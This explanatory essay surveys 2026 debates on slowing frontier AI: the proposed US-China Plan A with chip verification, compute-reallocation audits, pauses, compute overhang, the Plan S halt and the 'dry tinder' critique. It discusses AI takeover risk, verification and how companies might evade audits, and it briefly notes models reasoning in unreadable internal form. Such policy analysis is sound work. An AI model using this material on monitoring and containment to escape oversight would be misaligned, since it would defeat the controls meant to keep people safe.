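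Larsen also asks how much a covert project could gain from legitimate ones by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and whether governments could tell early on that nobody was able to steal model weights. In the scenario, governments are confident enough of this to resume scaling by January 2030. Larsen said that the date could be later without harming the plan, but that the plan partly depends on the parties eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible.

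### Whether the monitoring technology will be ready

Inspectors can count chips with existing methods, but checking what the chips are doing is harder. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years, given a serious effort. It proposed installing hardware built only for verification. Alexander estimated that the technology in Plan A would take one to two years. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since according to Rodriguez and Cox the initial hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and add at most about 1% to the price of a new data centre.

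None of this equipment is ready to use. David (in Somerville) (2026) pointed out in a December survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on. David disclaims any expertise, but the point follows from the state of the technology. It also makes the timing of Plan A important. A deal in 2029 would leave time to build the equipment if governments start soon. If a crisis forced a deal in 2027, governments would have to choose between turning off a large part of the economy's computing and trusting each other.

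Larsen has worked on a partial answer that companies could adopt sooner. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed that each AI company keep a database of every job its chips run, recording the user, chip type and time. The company would sort the jobs into those that advance AI capabilities and those that do not, such as serving customers or watching for misuse. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a company that is not slowing down uses about two thirds of its compute for capabilities research. A company that is slowing down uses 20% for that research and about half to serve customers.

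Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a real slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They also acknowledge that nobody has a precise definition of capabilities research. These are serious limits for a treaty between rivals, but the scheme would still give auditors practice on companies in one country before two governments had to depend on it.

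China might not accept such checks even if they work. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) used past cooperation between the two countries to study the possibilities and limits of verification. They argue that it could let the two countries cooperate on more kinds of risk, because each could be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

### Why either country would keep the agreement

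Alexander says China has two motives to sign. Its leaders would share American worries about fast, disruptive and possibly catastrophic AI, and China is behind, so an enforced tie would suit them. The second motive weakens as the plan succeeds, because China has less to gain from a tie once published research has helped its companies catch up. By then the United States will have given up its lead and may regret it.

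The record of arms control is discouraging too, as Alexander acknowledged. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Alexander and the plan both recommend that governments finish what they want to do under the agreement within a decade or two. This is a sensible response to the danger that the agreement will decay, but it means alignment has to be solved in that time, and nobody knows whether it can be.

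Each side's threat to destroy the other's new data centres gives both a further reason to comply, since a country that left the agreement would lose much of the compute it had gained. The threat works only to the extent that each government believes the other would carry it out. One critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, expects an attempt at the plan to miss the plan's own goals and to destroy things the critic values.

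A reader of the launch post doubted that American politicians would even propose the deal. The reader wrote that most of them treat AI and China as separate issues, and that a president alarmed about AI might simply take over the companies. The reader also doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. The authors know that the politics are bad. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was good to recommend the right thing even to people who would probably not listen. That is a reason to publish the plan, but whether anyone could carry it out remains an open question.

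### Whether to publish dangerous research

Some critics think that publishing AI research would defeat the purpose of the plan. If someone published an algorithm that made AI superhuman on modest hardware, counting large data centres would no longer help. They would restrict publication, as the United States did with military radar and nuclear weapons. Larsen's toy model supports their worry, because every published improvement reduces the computing power needed to build dangerous AI, for covert projects as well as inspected ones.

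Defenders of the plan reply that it would deliberately slow algorithmic research and get most of its progress from adding chips, because algorithms, unlike chips in inspected data centres, can spread to covert projects. They also think secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. If the two governments alone knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

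The reply is strong on the last point, since a secret shared by two rivals is a poor basis for trust between them. It is weaker on the first point, because governments can tell companies which experiments not to run but cannot rule out that someone elsewhere will have the decisive idea. Under this plan, that person could draw on the whole published literature. As one response to criticism by Tom Davidson, Larsen has conceded that limiting compute instead of algorithms would make the plan easier to enforce.

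### Starting at home, or building AI together

Larsen wrote that the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a published critique of *AI 2040*, "gestures at" something similar to the domestic-first version of Plan A. This version addresses one large worry about Plan A, that American safety would have to wait for a treaty with China. The United States could begin at once, and the monitoring it built for its own companies could later serve an international agreement.

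The argument against the United States slowing down alone is that China may carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. The same concern leads the scenario's president to negotiate. Whether to regulate at home first or negotiate first therefore depends on how large the American lead is and how much of it a slowdown would use up. Kokotajlo seems to have moved in the same direction as Larsen. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, he favoured regulating at home first and then inviting China to match the rules.

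Larsen also asked for detailed scenarios of other international schemes that might compete with Plan A. Under one, countries would limit the number of AI chips they own or make each year, much as earlier treaties limited weapons. Another is a "CERN for AI". In 2023 he used that term for a laboratory for safety experiments inside a larger agency, but it now means an international project to develop frontier AI itself, while regulators keep every other developer well behind. Inspectors would have one leading project to watch instead of dozens, but whoever ran it would have the concentrated power that Plan A is meant to avoid.

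### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Serious talks between the US and Chinese governments began two months after the plan came out. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two sides did not discuss export controls on chips. About a week later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they chose to call "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). New commitments by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other American firms had already given the subject some momentum. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026)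 collected experts' reactions to those commitments.

An incident channel would be useful under any version of Larsen's proposals, because two governments that can warn each other about an accident are less likely to mistake it for an attack. It is much more limited than Plan A, in which each country declares its chips and admits the other's inspectors. Plan A relies on monitoring chips, and the negotiators excluded the existing dispute over chips from their September talks.

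## Whether to pause, halt or slow AI development

In his 2023 essay, Larsen wrote that he was "not advocating for a pause right now" and favoured "building the capacity of the world to create a long pause". He thought a pause without other measures would only postpone the danger, because afterwards "someone could just build a dangerous AI system slightly later".

### Six months, a year, or until AI is safe

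Larsen thought a six-month pause would probably just delay training runs that companies had already scheduled, and that the companies would spend the time stockpiling chips and improving their algorithms. He expected a one-year pause to delay capabilities a little, but thought a significant jump would follow when it ended. He saw real value only in a pause that lasted until developers had safety measures robust enough for deployment.

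He also thought that stopping only the largest training runs was "a shallow intervention", because it left the main causes of progress alone. His colleagues have since modelled a similar case. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considered a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, while other research continued. The median estimate was that this would delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but even twice that delay would support Larsen's 2023 claim.

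### Compute overhang

The jump after a pause would come from a *compute overhang*, the chips and algorithms that accumulate while no one is allowed to use them for a larger training run. Suppose governments ban any run larger than the current record for a year. Chip factories keep delivering, and researchers keep finding better algorithms through small experiments. When the ban ends, a company can use the new chips and algorithms in one run. At the growth rate Larsen assumed, its next model would have ten times the effective compute of the last. Developers would skip the intermediate models that they would otherwise have built and studied.

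Larsen did not expect this jump to bring AI all the way back to its earlier path, because AI progress is self-reinforcing. His example was OpenAI, which could raise money much more easily after it released GPT-4. With no new models to show, companies would attract less investment and accumulate less during the pause. To put made-up numbers on this, suppose effective compute grew fivefold during a one-year pause instead of tenfold. Developers would come out with half the effective compute they would otherwise have had. At the normal rate of tenfold a year, they would make up the difference in

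$$\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.3 \text{ years}.$$

A twelve-month pause would then have a lasting effect of less than four months.

Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that AI capabilities would also keep improving during the pause. If the limit is on raw compute, better algorithms will produce more capable models within the same limit. If it is on effective compute, officials have to keep lowering the permitted amount of raw compute, and companies can still get better results from finished models by running them more effectively.

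Two other replies to the essay questioned whether the jump had to happen. Greg Colbourn argued that governments could lift a pause by raising the compute limit in steps and testing the models trained at each step. This would work, but it needs a regulator that can enforce the limit and judge the test results, and Larsen wanted governments to build that regulator first. Colbourn agreed that a pause needed other measures alongside it. He used "pause" to mean a global halt until there was a consensus on safety, and he accepted that it might be permanent.

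A commenter called tlevin asked how much chip supply would respond to a pause. The commenter thought the jump at the end of a pause would be huge if the next 20 years of chip production were already fixed, but much less worrying if Nvidia cut its research budget and the manufacturer TSMC shelved a factory or two. The commenter had heard that the industry plans far ahead but expected at least some reduction. This reply applies more to longer pauses, because a chipmaker has little reason to cancel a factory over a six-month stop but might well cancel one if a ban had no end date. The overhang is therefore a stronger objection to short pauses, which Larsen already thought were of little use.

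The same commenter explained why a jump could do harm even if the pause had gained time. Safety research may be most productive when AI is close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study and work with systems like the ones they fear. A jump could shorten that period. Much of the 2026 disagreement about halting AI depends on this point.

### Plan S and the case for a halt

The AI Futures Project contrasts Plan A with four alternatives, of which Plan S is closest to the long pause Larsen had in mind in 2023. In his July 2026 post, Larsen described it as a halt to all frontier progress, intended to last at least a few years. Versions of the plan differ over what would allow development to resume, which might be progress in alignment, lie detectors, human minds copied onto computers, or enhanced human intelligence.

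MIRI, Larsen's former employer, has drafted a treaty for such a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They consider that risk unacceptable even if the estimate is right, since governments demand strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. In their view, tight regulation would not be enough, because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. This argument counts directly against the licensing agency Larsen proposed in 2023.

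Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025 that took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. People could still use existing AI systems.

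Better algorithms would steadily weaken a compute limit, so the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this ban. This seems the weakest part of the scheme, because it is much harder to inspect what researchers are thinking about than to count chips.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement, the world would give up beneficial AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak sensitive information. They also see some risk of authoritarian abuse, though less than on the current path. They concede that the political will for an agreement does not exist, but warn that delay could make one impossible to monitor as chips spread and algorithms improve.

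A halt has the advantage of being simple. Under Plan A, regulators would have to decide repeatedly, under commercial pressure, whether the next level of capability was safe. Under Plan S, they would allow no further increase until there was a very strong consensus to proceed. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published on the AI Futures Project's own blog, makes this advantage look larger. Westover wrote that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expected decisions based on such cases to be unprincipled and to give companies a stamp of approval for continuing. He was criticising a scheme for slowing AI companies now, but Plan A's regulators could have the same trouble each time they allowed more capable models. Plan A addresses this by relying on containment, which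 avoids having to prove that the AIs are aligned, but officials would still have to judge whether the containment would hold.

### Whether a halt would last

Plan A's main objection to a halt is that it would eventually break down. One author, speaking for himself, put the chance that an international deal would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years at roughly 35–40%. If Plan A's deal collapsed after three years, governments would still have three years of alignment research done with steadily better AIs, whereas a halt under Plan S would have gained them the same time but much less useful work. The same author guessed, without confidence, that a halt was more likely to collapse than Plan A's deal, because better AIs could help develop technology that stabilises a deal.

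His estimate is a problem for Plan A as well. If the risk stayed the same in the second five years, the chance of a deal failing or decaying within a decade would be between

$$1 - 0.65^2 \approx 58\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.60^2 = 64\%.$$

Plan A needs about a decade, and it depends on the AIs it produces making the deal more stable over that time. Some critics expect the AIs to make it less stable. They argue that a ban on training new systems is a natural line for countries to agree on, and that a deal that allows such training will be weaker.

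*Introducing Plan A* gives two further reasons not to wait too long. Once chips and algorithms improve enough to train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, inspectors will no longer be able to enforce any agreement. A long delay also leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Alexander thought these reasons supported a delay of decades rather than centuries. Many versions of Plan S allow for a delay of decades, so these reasons are stronger objections to a permanent halt than to a long one.

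People who prefer a halt also have to say how they would use the time. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader proposed enhancing human intelligence so that wiser people could decide what to do about superintelligence. A Plan A author replied that raising the intelligence of the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years and still very unlikely within 60. A small number of enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. But an author also called Plan S "a serious proposal" that "might even be better than Plan A".

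Larsen lists an indefinite halt among the plans "potentially competitive with Plan A". He would like someone to write it up as a detailed scenario, because he thinks working through a plan year by year exposes difficulties that a general description can hide.

### "Dry tinder"

Plan A has an overhang problem of its own. Tom Davidson describes it in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, which compares the plan to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. Plan A holds back software progress from about 2030 but lets companies keep adding chips. By Davidson's reading of the plan's figures, the world's AI compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He takes each tenfold increase to make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be

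$$5^2 = 25$$

times faster than without the plan, and in 2040 it would be $5^4 = 625$ times faster. A process that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

Unused algorithms would accumulate too. Companies would publish their discoveries, and the countries in the agreement would ban the ones they considered too dangerous to use. A government that broke the agreement could use all the banned algorithms at once. Davidson thinks this makes the agreement unstable, because a country that fears a rival is about to cheat has a strong reason to cheat first.

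This is close to Larsen's 2023 objection to a short pause, that companies would stockpile compute and refine their algorithms while they waited. Plan A would have them do both with official approval, but inspectors would watch the chips, and governments would use them for alignment research in the meantime. The stockpile becomes dangerous only if the deal fails, which the co-author estimates is quite likely.

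Davidson also doubts that a government would carry out Plan A's threat to destroy a rival's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops each side from striking, but under Plan A it would stop China from destroying American data centres after an American breach, since China would expect to lose its own. He does not think the objection is decisive. If a race to superintelligence is 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster explosion can hardly make things worse, but if the risk is 10% and a shortage of compute would have prevented a rapid explosion anyway, Plan A could create a new danger.

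### How much slower with a tenth of the compute

Davidson's arithmetic and most proposals for controlling chips depend on how strongly compute affects the speed of AI progress. Larsen cites his team's best guess, which is that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow progress sixfold.

The calculation compares two versions of one company that start with equally capable AI. One of them loses nine tenths of the compute it uses for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training. At first its progress is ten times slower, because it has a tenth of the chips for training. Its search for better algorithms also slows, but by a smaller factor, $k$, because research output does not fall in full proportion to compute. Software progress therefore makes up some of the lost ground. But the company now needs better algorithms than its twin to reach any given capability, so it uses up the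 easy improvements sooner. If $\beta$ measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find, the slowdown settles at

$$N = \left(k \times 10^{\beta}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

When improvements do not get harder, $\beta$ is zero and the slowdown is $k$. The slowdown approaches the full factor of ten when improvements get harder very fast. With illustrative values of $k = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, it is $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3.

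The published figure is the median from many runs of the team's forecasting model, with different values for the uncertain quantities. One important input, how much research depends on compute for experiments, came from a poll of AI researchers. The model also treats all AI progress as a single continuous training run. In reality, the company would sometimes have to train a model from scratch, which would make the slowdown somewhat greater.

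An acceleration that would take one year with all the compute would take about six years with a tenth of it (the team's 80% interval is three and a half to eight years). That would give safety researchers about five more years, but only if the cut lasts throughout. If the co-author is right about how fast deals break down or weaken, the agreement enforcing the cut has more than a one-in-three chance of doing so within those six years.

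### Limiting chips instead of algorithms

Davidson would reverse Plan A's approach by having governments ban new data centres and chip factories while letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement failed, there would then be much less computing power available for rapid AI development. Larsen accepts that someone could design a version of Plan A like this, and he also lists "GPU arms control", the treaty limit on each country's chips, as a separate alternative to Plan A. In the launch thread, one person who had worked on the scenario thought that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years on their own.

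The main drawback of starting with software is safety. Adding chips lets developers run larger models that still reason in readable text, while better software may lead to models that reason in internal numbers nobody can read. Software also leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do. Davidson was unsure which approach was safer overall, but he leaned towards starting with software because it keeps more options open. Governments that limit chips can build more later, whereas governments that have built them will be very reluctant to destroy them. He is right about the chips, but the same argument counts against starting with software, because nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it has spread. To limit that spread, he suggests better security and algorithms that work only on very large systems, and his plan depends on those measures working.

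A more drastic version of Plan S would dismantle the factories and machines that make advanced chips. One Plan A author thought this might be as good as Plan A, or better. But he worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips might give a country a large advantage in a world that had destroyed its other chips, whereas it would give little advantage in a world full of inspected data centres.

### From a future pause to an early one

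In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) explained the appeal of the word "pace". He thought halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, whereas pacing means speeding up or slowing down depending on how well security and institutions keep up.

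*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a response that Larsen helped to write, tentatively proposed ways to slow American companies first. It argued that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy or steal. In November, Dean and Larsen proposed that from January 2027 companies should spend no more than 15% of their compute on capabilities research. They roughly estimated that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They thought a year was most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and wanted governments to use it to set up Plan A or Plan S. Larsen's 2023 condition still applies, so the delay is worth having only if governments build something lasting before it ends.

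In a post for the project on 1 December 2026, Lifland went further, saying that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. The two countries would then negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies should resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Larsen did not sign the post, but it recommends something he had declined to recommend in 2023.

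Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and believes that companies can build it safely. Lifland replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need an international agreement.

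Some supporters of a global pause oppose stopping alone. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticised people who want safety-minded companies to stop unilaterally with no plan for what happens if the race continues. He preferred that those companies keep their lead and use it for alignment research at the last possible moment. Lifland's proposal does include a plan for failure, but an American pause would use up some of the lead that plan depends on. Scher and colleagues estimated that the lead was only about six months in late 2025, and treaty negotiations could easily take longer than that.
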